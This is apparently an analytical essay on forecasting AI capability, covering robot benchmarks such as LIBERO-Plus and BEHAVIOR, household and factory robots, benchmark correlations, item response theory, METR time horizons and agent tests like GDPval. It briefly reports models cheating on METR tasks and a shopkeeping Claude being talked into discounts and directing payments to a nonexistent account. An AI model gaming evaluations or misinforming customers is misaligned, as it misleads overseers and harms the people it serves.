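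These results are for policies from 2025, and newer ones do much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a model that predicts future video frames as well as actions. It succeeded on 98.2% of the original tasks and 87.8% of the LIBERO-Plus versions. When the starting poses were changed, it succeeded 96.2% of the time, while none of the ten earlier policies had exceeded about 50%. It still had difficulty with changed viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects. In *RoboSeed* (2026), another model scored 96.75% on the original tasks and 80.03% on the altered ones without extra training.

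Within a year of the 2025 collapse, it was clear that this kind of robot learning had not reached its limit. But the standard score is still a poor guide to reliability, because the failure rate rose almost sevenfold for the first model (from 1.8% to 12.2%) and about sixfold for the second.

### Whole chores in simulated houses

LIBERO's tasks are short, while the BEHAVIOR Challenge, run by Stanford researchers, tests robots on entire chores in seven simulated houses, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. A two-armed robot on wheels has to finish each chore within 1.5 times the average human time. For training, the organizers supply 200 human demonstrations of each of the 100 chores, about 1,950 hours in all.

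Progress has been fast. In 2025, when the challenge had 50 chores, the winning team's robot completed 12.4% of its attempts. In 2026 the winner completed 48.2%, according to He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*. Their own robot came second with 41.2%. In the team's own tests, it also completed 38.1% of attempts at the original 50 chores, under a tighter time limit than in 2025, so easier new chores don't explain the improvement.

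The team also found that 79.5% of its test cases had been solved by at least one of its many trial configurations, and took this as a sign of large potential. The figure is less impressive than it looks, because three independent attempts, each with the 40.9% success rate the team averaged in its own tests, would produce at least one success about 79% of the time. The team ran far more than three evaluations, so some cases must have failed nearly every time.

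Average scores hide large differences between chores. One system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) cooked a brisket in seven of ten attempts but failed every attempt to clean a patio. When it tidied a bathroom, it met 70% of the goal conditions on average but finished the job in only two of ten attempts.

Larchenko and colleagues, who had won in 2025, sorted their failed attempts by cause on ten chores they reviewed in both years, splitting an attempt when it had several causes. Failures from doing steps in the wrong order fell by about half, from 13.0 to 6.7 attempts. Dexterity failures, such as dropping or misplacing an object, rose from 29.8 to 32.2. They think more attempts now reach the difficult handling, which would make dexterity look worse even if the robot had improved. Unfamiliar object positions may also have hurt performance. On a bacon-cooking chore,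 the policy's average score fell from 0.757 to zero in a year. In seven of the ten later attempts, the tray was on a fridge shelf about 41 cm lower than in any demonstration, though the other three attempts also scored zero.

Language models have recently begun to control robots directly, by writing short programs that measure positions and request movements. Larchenko and colleagues let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra practice in the simulator and then take over from their own policy on 14 chores where that policy was weak. Astra's average score was 0.639, against 0.108 for the policy, where 1 means that every attempt succeeded in full. They chose these chores partly because Astra had already done better on them, so the gap is larger than it would be on a random selection. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), agents that practiced 128 times on each of six chores scored 46.5% on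 average, compared with 8.2% for the 2025 winner.

The simulator made this much easier than it would be in a kitchen. Astra could save a scene just before a difficult step and retry it, and the simulation paused while Astra reasoned. An attempt typically took 17 times as long as the movements alone and cost tens of dollars. The simulated depth camera located objects to within about a thousandth of a millimeter, far more exactly than a real one could. Astra's scores show that a general model can work out how to do unfamiliar chores, but they aren't an estimate of how often it would succeed in a real home.

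A third-party test from November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, found the same unevenness between tasks. Each model controlled a simulated humanoid in ten tasks, with five practice attempts at each and then ten attempts in new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100. It played every melody on a toy piano and got every sum right on an abacus, and every model walked to its destination without trouble. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and none of them ended with any laundry in the washing machine. Someone who had seen only the walking and the piano might well have expected the models to manage the dishes too.

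### Real rooms that the robot has not seen

Tests with real robots are slower and harder to compare, because two laboratories rarely have the same table, lighting or objects. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, dealt with this by asking evaluators at seven universities to choose their own scenes and tasks. Evaluators ran two policies one after the other from the same starting conditions, without knowing which was which, and recorded which one they preferred. The group collected 612 comparisons of seven policies. To check the method, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for 4,284 attempts in all.

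RoboArena's blind comparisons ranked the policies more accurately than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks. So a small, standardized set of tasks was a worse guide to wider performance than a varied sample, even though all the tests used the same type of arm. The comparisons show which policy is better, but a buyer also needs to know how often the better one fails.

Some robots have carried skills into new homes. Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 in homes absent from its training data and reported meaningful generalization, though it called the model far from perfect. The variety of the training homes mattered a great deal. With data from about a hundred homes, the model did almost as well in a new home as a version trained in that home. A new home had become another case of a familiar kind for the model, much as a new city is for a Waymo car.

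Its successor, π0.7, also transferred skills between machines. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes the "first signs" that the model can recombine skills from different tasks. One test used an industrial two-armed robot for which the company had no folding data. The robot folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate, about the same as experienced human operators on their first try with that robot, The Decoder reports. In an early experiment with an air fryer, the model's success rate rose from 5% to 95% after the researchers spent half an hour improving their description of the task, according to BusinessGhana. The first result badly understated what the model could do, but a customer who phrased the request in the wrong way would still get the 5% success rate.

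The clearest evidence that data on human behavior helps robots in unfamiliar rooms comes from Figure's trials in 30 homes that were new to its humanoids. The robots had a 56% success rate, while a version trained without Figure's dataset of human behavior had a 9% success rate, as Salvador reports. The company's chief executive, Adcock (2026), said the robots worked there without any new training. They tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. Figure chose the homes and tasks itself, and 56% is still low for household use. If each task succeeded independently at that rate, the robot would finish all three in about 18% of homes.

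A different approach needs no new training of the movements. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected GPT Astra to a small library of existing skills, such as walking, picking things up and opening drawers, and gave it a memory of where it had seen objects. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the humanoid robot gathered coffee bags, threw away spoiled cartons and fetched medicine that was out of view. These demonstrations show that the approach can work, but not how often it does.

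At humanoid games in Beijing in August 2026, teams could control their robots remotely in the household, restaurant and shop events for half the points. Most did so, according to *全自主参赛拿下三项金牌，具身智能从赛场测试迈向真实场景应用* (张, 2026). A team maximizing its expected score should accept that penalty only if it thinks a human operator will score more than twice as much as its software. Galbot, a Chinese robot maker, ran its robots autonomously and won all three events. In the household event, its robot had to stop its work to collect a parcel and then resume where it had left off. The article is promotional, but if the results are right, most of the field was well behind Galbot, at least in those teams' own estimation.

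### Robots at work

Paid work gives better evidence about reliability, although companies decide what to disclose. In February 2026, Physical Intelligence published results from two partners that use its π0.6 model. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a laundry robot at a cleaning business worked autonomously 92% of the time and that another robot packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse.

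The other 8% of the laundry robot's time comes to about 38 minutes in an eight-hour shift. One person could look after at most 12 of these robots, and only if no two needed help at once. The order-packing partner also relies on people, and in the same announcement it credited the newer model with "less fatigue for our remote intervention team". Remote help may make business sense in a warehouse, where many robots do similar work. It is harder to sell to a family that owns one robot and doesn't want strangers looking through its cameras.

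When the robot maker 1X began taking orders for its NEO humanoid in October 2025, it planned to have employees remotely guide the robot through chores it couldn't yet do. Buyers would then learn little about how reliable the robot was on its own unless 1X also published how often its employees stepped in.

Humanoid robots in factories have mostly done work that factories already make easy. Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had run for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. This is an achievement for a walking machine with hands, but the robots repeated one operation at one station with known parts, so the record is better evidence of durability than of the ability to clear a kitchen table. Shops are closer to the middle of the task distribution because their goods and customers change. Galbot says its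 robots run small stores at about 200 sites in nearly 50 Chinese cities, though the company also designs the shelves and the space around them.

Physical Intelligence's business also involves preparation. In October 2026 it opened its newest models to outside developers, who upload data from their own robots and tasks and then train the model further (Physical Intelligence, *Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). The general model reduces how much data each new job needs, but some is still needed. According to Dina's *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (2026), the company was discussing a valuation of about $20 billion that month, had no revenue, and acknowledged that real-world applications "are not easy".

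### Can robots learn dexterity from video?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose forecast about driverless taxis was too pessimistic, argues in a September 2025 essay, *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, that most humanoid companies are collecting the wrong data and that today's humanoids won't become dexterous however much investors spend on training them. Companies such as Figure and Tesla train robots largely on videos of people doing tasks. A video shows where the hands go but not what they feel, and a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. Brooks adds that machine learning succeeded with speech and images after engineers had spent decades learning how to capture and prepare those signals. Nobody has a comparable tradition for touch. If he is right, training on more video will produce robots that move like people but can't handle objects as people do.

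Those who disagree expect larger models and more varied data to make up for much of what is missing. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence published research on how the ability to learn robot tasks from human video emerges as models grow. It also reported that its latest model could do several very difficult manipulation tasks after further training on them. Figure's rise from 9% to 56% also supports this view, since the added data came from human behavior. And although Astra had no sense of touch in the BEHAVIOR simulator, it succeeded in every attempt at installing smoke detectors, a chore on which the trained policy scored only 0.10.

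So Brooks was wrong if he meant that data from people would contribute little to household work. His narrower claim about dexterity has held up better. A robot can handle towels and bedding with a grip that is a few centimeters off, and simulated contact is simpler than real contact. Brooks would expect the dishwasher and laundry failures, and the dexterity errors that didn't decline in BEHAVIOR. But models that simply need more practice would also produce these results, so they can't show whether he is right.

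Household robots may not need human dexterity to be useful. Brooks himself predicts plenty of humanoid robots within fifteen years, though he expects them to look like neither today's models nor people. He is less hopeful about cost, and suggests in remarks quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025) that shrinking today's machines might cut their price by a factor of four at most, far less than the price of computing has fallen. A robot that needs help with one chore in ten might be worth the price of a washing machine but not that of a car.

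## How well success on some tasks predicts success on others

The best evidence that ability carries over from one task to another comes from language models. Few companies have built robotaxis or household robots, but researchers have given the same tests to hundreds of language models. The models that do well on one test usually do well on others. If a single ability explains this pattern, it supports the fourth premise of the inference from the ends to the middle, which is that one ability causes success throughout.

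Researchers measure the pattern with a *correlation*, a number that is 1 when two sets of scores rise together perfectly, 0 when they have no such relationship, and −1 when one falls steadily as the other rises. A *rank correlation* uses only the order of the models. The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.68 for benchmarks from different fields, such as mathematics and coding, not far below the 0.79 for benchmarks from the same field. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive.

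### The general factor

The psychologist Charles Spearman described the same pattern in people's test results in 1904 and explained it with a *general factor*, one ability that contributes to every test. *Factor analysis* looks for a small number of hidden variables that would account for the correlations among many tests. With a single factor, the model is:

score on a test = loading × general factor + a part specific to that test

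The scores and the factor are in standard units, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A test's *loading* is how strongly it depends on the factor. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. For example, if three tests have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 reproduce them (0.9 × 0.8, 0.9 × 0.7 and 0.8 × 0.7). Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variation that the factor explains, here 81%, 64% and 49%.

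A single factor can usually match three positive correlations with its three loadings, so this example proves little. With twelve tests, it has only 12 loadings to match 66 correlations. In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) analyzed twelve benchmarks from a public leaderboard in July 2026, using the 96 model configurations with scores on all of them. Using a standard rule for counting factors, Zhu found only one. When Zhu extracted three anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variation.

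A related method, *principal component analysis*, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half the variation in a larger set of benchmarks with many missing scores.

Researchers disagree about the number of factors. Zhu cites one study that found three factors across 29 models and another that found eight across 60. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements mainly to changes in the models tested and to benchmark sets that cover too little of what models might do.

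In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used these hidden dimensions to forecast model performance, through what they called observational scaling laws. An ordinary scaling law relates a model's performance to the size of its training run, and finding one requires training many models. An observational law instead uses the scores of existing models. According to Zhu's summary, the method reduces those scores to a few principal components and uses them to predict other results, including those on agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps.

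### Item response theory and capability indices

Factor analysis works with whole test scores. Item response theory, which Kordi and colleagues used to sort questions by difficulty, works with single tasks. A fuller version adds a task's *discrimination*, which is how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, use this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

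If the discrimination is 1, a model succeeds 73% of the time when its ability is one unit above a task's difficulty and 27% of the time when it is one unit below. If the discrimination is 3, the figures are 95% and 5%.

A computer fits the formula by searching for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best match a table of successes and failures. The table can have gaps. If one model took tests A and B and another took B and C, their results on B put all three tests on one scale, so researchers can compare models that have few tests in common.

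Liu and colleagues found that the resulting difficulties for models explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of the time METR's tasks take people. Each additional unit of difficulty went with about 2.26 times as much human time. For software tasks like METR's, this supports the second premise, that tasks get steadily harder along one scale. But Liu and colleagues had to leave out tasks that no model had solved from a set of cybersecurity tasks, because the method can't estimate their difficulty reliably. So the method can't show how far away the middle is if no system has yet succeeded at any task there.

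The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach to combine 41 whole benchmarks into a single score. A model scores higher by doing better on harder benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI set it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

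Epoch also calculates indices for single fields. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well in mathematics as you would expect from a model with a general index of 160, but less well in other fields. A very specialized model can be excellent in its own field and still have a low general index.

### One ability or many separate efforts

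High correlations between benchmark scores don't prove that a single ability underlies them. Epoch AI contrasts two explanations. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but models would get better at a task no developer had worked on in the deep world, whereas in the contingent world they would improve at it only once someone paid for the work.

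Some evidence favors the contingent world. Epoch's second principal component, which was only borderline significant, separated models that were good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Claude, which Anthropic had focused on agentic coding. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) still found the pattern, though for two recent models the gap in mathematics was under one point. Epoch considers this weak evidence. A test of something unusual that no developer had trained for would be more informative.

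In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose dropping the idea of an underlying ability and measuring a model's average success over the whole range of tasks that matter. This avoids a doubtful assumption, but it requires a sample from every part of the range, including the middle. A forecaster who had such a sample wouldn't need to infer anything from the ends.

Zhu asked whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps and tools, measure anything that academic benchmarks don't, a question that interests buyers and regulators. Four of the twelve benchmarks were economic, and they didn't form a factor of their own in the factor analysis.

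Zhu then hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%, so a single number misses only a little. The three factors also improved predictions of the academic benchmarks, which suggests that what the average misses isn't specific to economic work. The gain disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees, although those methods fitted the data less well. The most important limit for a forecaster is that the eleven predictors always included the other three economic benchmarks, so the 77% doesn't measure how well academic tests alone would predict paid work.

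### How much a correlation narrows a forecast

Suppose a forecaster knows a system's score at one end and wants to predict its score in the middle. If r is the correlation between the two, and the relationship is roughly a straight line, then:

remaining uncertainty = original uncertainty × √(1 − r²)

With a correlation of 0.9, knowing the end score reduces the standard deviation of the forecast's error by 56%. The reduction is about 32% with a correlation of 0.73, Epoch's median, and only 13% with a correlation of 0.5. A 50% reduction requires a correlation of 0.87.

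If success rates at both ends and in the middle all have correlations of 0.73 with one another, knowing the rate at one end cuts the uncertainty about the middle by 32%, and knowing both cuts it by 38%. The second end adds little because the first already provides most of the same information.

The correlation also depends on which models are in the sample. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises it, because a model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test. In an invented example, a model's score on each test is its ability plus a part specific to that test, and the specific parts have a standard deviation of 1. Among models from many years, whose abilities have a standard deviation of 3, the correlation between two tests is 3² / (3² + 1²) = 0.9. It falls to 1² / (1² + 1²) = 0.5 among models released in the same season, whose abilities have a standard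 deviation of 1.

The end score leaves an uncertainty of about 1.4 units in the first case and 1.2 in the second. The 56% cut is large because the forecaster started out not knowing even roughly when the model was made, not because the final forecast is more precise. Someone comparing this year's models should expect a cut closer to 13%.

Real data show some of this effect. In Zhu's study, release timing and model scale alone explained 46% of the variation in the economic scores. When Zhu removed the trend over time from every benchmark, the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with so few models, the true drop could be zero.

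### Rankings and levels

A correlation between scores on two sets of tasks measures whether models that do better on one also tend to do better on the other, not how well any model does. Suppose five models score 95%, 96%, 97%, 98% and 99% at an easy end, and 10%, 12%, 14%, 16% and 18% in the middle. The correlation is 1, yet the best model fails 82% of the tasks in the middle. If every middle score were 70 points higher, the correlation would still be 1.

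To predict a model's score on the middle tasks from its score on the end tasks, a forecaster needs both scores for some earlier models and can fit a line to them. The prediction is most reliable for a new model that resembles the earlier ones. If the new model has a better end score than any of them, the forecaster must extend the line beyond the data, where the relationship between the scores may change.

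Even the ranking of models on one set of tasks may not hold on another. Gevers and Daelemans (2026, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*) gave 23 open models four well-known tests of common sense and eight tasks that depend on unstated everyday knowledge. Scores on the four tests consistently helped predict how unfamiliar model families would do on two of the tasks, which involved mistaken beliefs and physical changes in a story, and helped a little on a third. On the other five, they helped on only one of the two scoring measures or not at all.

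On average, a model's rank differed by six places between a test and a task. If the two rankings were unrelated, the average difference among 23 models would be 7.7 places. Three of the tasks had fewer than 65 items, so chance probably explains part of the disagreement. The models were also older and mostly small. Still, a company that picked its model from a leaderboard of common-sense tests would often have picked the wrong one for its task.

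### Tests that everyone passes

A test is *saturated* when the best systems all score close to the maximum. If they all score 99%, the remaining differences are mostly luck, and the scores can't predict which system will do better at anything else. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

Under item response theory, two models can both nearly saturate an easy test and still differ widely on harder tasks. On a test of 100 questions with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, models with abilities of 5 and 7 would answer 99.3% and 99.9% of the questions correctly on average. The weaker model would get a perfect score about half the time, so a single sitting would often fail to separate them. On tasks in the middle with a difficulty of 6 and the same discrimination, they would succeed 27% and 73% of the time.

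*A benchmark is a sensor* points out that questions of similar difficulty can detect small differences in ability, but only near that difficulty. Questions of varied difficulty cover a wider range, but there are fewer at each level, so the results are noisier. An easy end that several systems have mastered works like a saturated test. It shows that all of them are above some level, but not which of them is closer to mastering the middle.

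*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) describes a way to learn more from easy tasks by looking at how a model solved them. The researchers first chose questions that the three best models from one six-month period had all answered correctly. Another language model, acting as judge, then read pairs of full transcripts of correct solutions and guessed which transcript in each pair came from the more capable model.

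The researchers knew the older models' abilities, so they could work out how the judge's choices related to differences in ability. They used that relationship to estimate the ability of models released in the next six months, then compared these estimates with the new models' measured ability on harder questions, which the judge had never seen.

Within a field, this worked well. The average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for simply assuming that each new model was as able as the average older one. The researchers then used transcripts from one field to predict ability in another. These are the errors for ability in coding:

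| Transcripts the judge read | Squared error in predicting coding ability |
|---|---|
| Coding | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.35 |
| Science | 1.59 |
| Mathematics | 2.52 |
| None (average of the older models) | 2.14 |

The squared error was 18 times as large with mathematics transcripts as with coding transcripts, and 11 times as large with science transcripts. A typical estimate therefore missed by about four times as much with mathematics and a little over three times as much with science. Neither mathematics nor science transcripts gave significantly better estimates than ignoring the transcripts.

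In the opposite direction, transcripts from coding and cybersecurity predicted ability in mathematics and science about as well as transcripts from mathematics and science did. The errors were between 0.08 and 0.31 for the former, and 0.42 and 0.21 for the latter.

In the coding and cybersecurity tasks, models worked over many steps and used tools. One plausible explanation is that a record of such work shows how a model plans, reasons and reacts to results, while a correct answer to an easy physics question shows much less. If so, success on multi-step work predicts success on self-contained problems better than the reverse. A forecaster who relies on an easy end made up of self-contained problems would then be predicting in the weaker direction. However, the main results cover only 16 new models, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the many steps or the subject matter made the difference.

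The method also failed once when applied to early 2025, with models from late 2024 as the reference. It underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models by two to three units. The old relationship between transcripts and ability no longer held, and the new models were much better than their solutions to easy questions suggested.

### Training towards the test

Developers know which tests buyers look at and can train their models on similar tasks. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) examined seven models that other groups had trained further to do well on SWE-bench, a test of fixing reported problems in real software. Almost half the problems in the standard version of SWE-bench come from one project, Django. The researchers gave each model three other kinds of coding task from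 Django and a separate set of programming puzzles.

In 18 of the 28 comparisons, the models did worse than before the extra training. Skywork-SWE, one of these models, rose from 7% to 38% on SWE-bench, but its success at repairing broken pieces of Django fell from 47% to 42%. Many of the changes were small and each result came from a single run, so the safest reading is that the extra training didn't carry over, rather than that it did harm. Shibaev and colleagues accept that when two models differ widely in general ability, the stronger one does better on most coding tasks. The scores are misleading mainly when models are similar in ability or when someone has trained one of them for the test.

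In the earlier example, the correlation between the end and the middle was 0.9. Suppose that training for the test raises some models' end scores much more than others', adding variation with a standard deviation of 2.8 units, and leaves their middle scores unchanged. The correlation falls to 0.67, and knowing a model's end score reduces the uncertainty in a forecast of its middle score by 26% rather than 56%.

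If every developer trained equally hard for every popular test, scores on those tests would stay highly correlated. The weakness would show only on other tasks, so a forecaster can't rule it out by checking that benchmark scores still rise together.

### When success should move a forecast

Correlations are calculated from many systems, but a forecast is often about one system and one date. Bayes' rule applies to that case. Under this rule, success at the easy ends should change the forecast only to the extent that such success is more likely when the system is close to mastering the middle than when it is far from doing so. Forecasters can sometimes estimate this likelihood ratio from records of earlier systems.

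Suppose a forecaster has records of 40 earlier systems, of which 10 mastered the middle of the task distribution within a year and 30 did not. Without further information, the chance that a similar new system will master it within a year is 25%, or odds of 1 to 3.

Success at one end of the distribution can help predict success in the middle. Of the 10 systems that mastered the middle, 6 had passed a certain hard test, compared with only 3 of the 30 that hadn't mastered it. A pass was therefore six times as likely among systems that mastered the middle (60% against 10%). If the new system passes, its odds of mastering the middle rise from 1:3 to 2:1, which is a rise in probability from 25% to 67%. The count of past systems gives the same figure, since 6 of the 9 that passed the test mastered the middle.

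Now suppose the end is an easy exam that all 10 near systems and 27 of the other 30 passed. Near systems were only 1.1 times as likely to pass as the others, so a pass raises the probability that a system will master the middle only from 25% to 27% (10 of the 37 systems that passed went on to do so). A perfect score on this exam should therefore change the forecast much less than a narrow pass on the hard test, even though it may look more impressive.

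Failing the easy exam would be stronger evidence about the middle tasks than passing it. All three systems that failed were far from handling those tasks, so a fourth failure would be a good reason to lower the forecast. Similarly, a car that couldn't keep to its lane on a highway in 2019 would have been unlikely to handle city streets, even though keeping to the lane was little reason to expect success there.

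A forecaster who uses results from both ends also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose 6 of the 10 near systems and 3 of the other 30 also passed a second hard test. If the results of the two tests are unrelated within each group, the forecaster can multiply the ratios, and passing both raises the probability to 92%. If the same nine systems passed both, the second pass adds no information and the probability stays at 67%. Highway driving and parking rely on much of the same hardware and vision software, so they probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

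Records like these exist for language models, but developers change their methods often enough to make old records unreliable. Far too few robotaxi and household robot systems exist to compile such records, so a forecaster has to estimate the ratio without them.

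## LLM agents on test tasks and on ordinary projects

LLM agents do well on short, fully specified tasks, such as fixing a reported bug, and on very hard or very large tasks whose results a computer can check. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and a computer checked every step. Earlier that year the programmer Jarred Sumner used Claude to port Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust. Claude ported about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days with one engineer supervising.

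The middle is ordinary office work. For example, a manager wants "something better" than the current welcome emails for new customers, the sales and legal departments disagree about what that means, and no program can score the result. This job is bigger than a bug fix and smaller than Bun, but like the billing project, it is harder to check than either.

Bun's size is also weaker evidence about long projects than it seems. METR counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as one long task. A port is fairly easy to split, and whoever writes it can check the old program to see what each part of the new one should do, which someone designing a new product can't.

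### How METR arrives at a time horizon

The professionals whom METR times on most of its tasks have about five years' experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so a task that took one person 2 hours and another 8 counts as 4 hours. It runs the model six times on every task, and reviewers look for runs that earned their score by cheating. One can write the curve that it fits to the results as:

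chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^slope)

A slope of 1 roughly fits the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At that slope, a model succeeds on 80% of tasks that are a quarter the length of its horizon and on 20% of tasks that are four times the length of its horizon.

The human times could be too long or too short. METR thinks they are probably too long, because the professionals lack the background that a regular employee would have for each task. But its average leaves out everyone who tried and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting those failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

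The doubling time is much more reliable, changing by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, but the growth from one model to the next stays the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error differed between short and long tasks. That could happen if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data.

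Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The reanalysis found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This means some of the earlier growth in horizons took less improvement than it seemed to. The same isn't true of the growth since early 2025, because the leading models had already passed 30 minutes.

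Long tasks are also scarce. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) identifies the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty. The suite had about 230 tasks, which ranged in length from one second to more than 20 hours, and none took over 30 hours. In May 2026 METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite.

### METR's results in November 2026

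METR responded by building harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks. If the pace continued, models would have an even chance of completing a month of this kind of work, about 167 hours, by the autumn of 2027.

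METR also tried tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the tests and found none useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

A count of zero useful designs gives little indication of how close a model is to producing one, because a model whose designs need one more revision gets the same score as a model whose designs are worthless. The philosophical arguments can be graded more finely, and the failure there is smaller, with models scoring below people but above zero.

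METR warns against treating its time horizons as a forecast about jobs. Its tasks are self-contained, while most jobs involve other people and results that no algorithm can score, and agents did worse on its messier tasks. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, and a horizon three orders of magnitude below 27 hours would be less than two minutes.

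Progress on tasks whose answers are easy to check, which suit reinforcement learning, didn't happen on its own either. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates the speed-up in AI progress to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to verify.

### Tests closer to paid work

In OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, a model produces one piece of professional work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. People from the same occupation then compare it with a human professional's version without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published a month later, uses whole projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. These projects took a person 29 hours on average.

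TheAgentCompany, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, places an agent in a simulated software firm, where it must find files and question simulated colleagues. In tau-bench, from the software company Sierra, an agent serves a simulated customer while following the company's rules, and the designers repeat each conversation to see whether the agent succeeds every time. Anthropic let Claude run a small, real shop in its San Francisco office, where it chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers.

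| Test | First result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 48% of the best model's work at least as good as the professional's (September 2025) | 83% (March 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% of projects good enough for a client (October 2025) | Below 5% (early 2026) |
| TheAgentCompany | 24% of tasks completed (December 2024) | 30% (2025) |
| tau-bench | Under half of tasks completed, and under a quarter of retail tasks in all eight tries (June 2024) | 97% in single tries at the telecom tasks of a successor test (August 2025) |
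| Anthropic's shop | Lost money (spring 2025) | Mostly profitable (late 2025) |

Models have improved a great deal since even the later results, so the low scores don't show what an agent could do in December 2026, but they do show that the gap between models and professionals closed much faster on some tasks than on others. In the autumn of 2025 the best models were close to professionals on GDPval and nearly useless on the Remote Labor Index, although both consist of work that people do for pay. GDPval supplies the documents and asks for a single deliverable. The Remote Labor Index uses longer freelance projects, many of which need several kinds of file that fit together, such as a floor plan and a matching 3D model.

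Most of the gap on GDPval closed within six months. OpenAI had designed GPT-5.2, the model that raised the score to 71% in December 2025, to be better at spreadsheets, presentations and other professional work, so the gain didn't simply follow from success on other tasks. The small rise on the Remote Labor Index over part of the same period suggests that this training carried over only weakly to whole projects. The six-point rise on TheAgentCompany is weak evidence because it came before most of the recent progress.

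In tau-bench's repeated trials, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks in one try, but only about 25% of them eight times running. If every task had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been 2% (0.61^8), so the failures were concentrated in certain tasks. A single-try score doesn't show how concentrated the failures are, so a score of 97% is compatible with anything from about 76% to 97% in eight tries. A company can send the failing requests to a person if they are always the same few, but it has to watch every request if the failures are random.

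When the telecom test appeared, no model had scored above 49%. Two months later, GPT-5 scored 97%. OpenAI had worked on that model's ability to carry out long sequences of tool use, which the test requires, so training aimed at that skill probably helped close this gap too.

In its first months as a shopkeeper, Claude let customers talk it into discounts, sold metal cubes below cost and told people to pay into an account that didn't exist. In the second round, Anthropic used newer models, gave the shopkeeper better records of stock and costs, and made it research prices and delivery times before quoting. The losses mostly stopped, though staff could still persuade it to make bad deals. The better records and the research step moved the job closer to the easy end of the distribution, much as leaving a difficult junction out of the service area does for a robotaxi.

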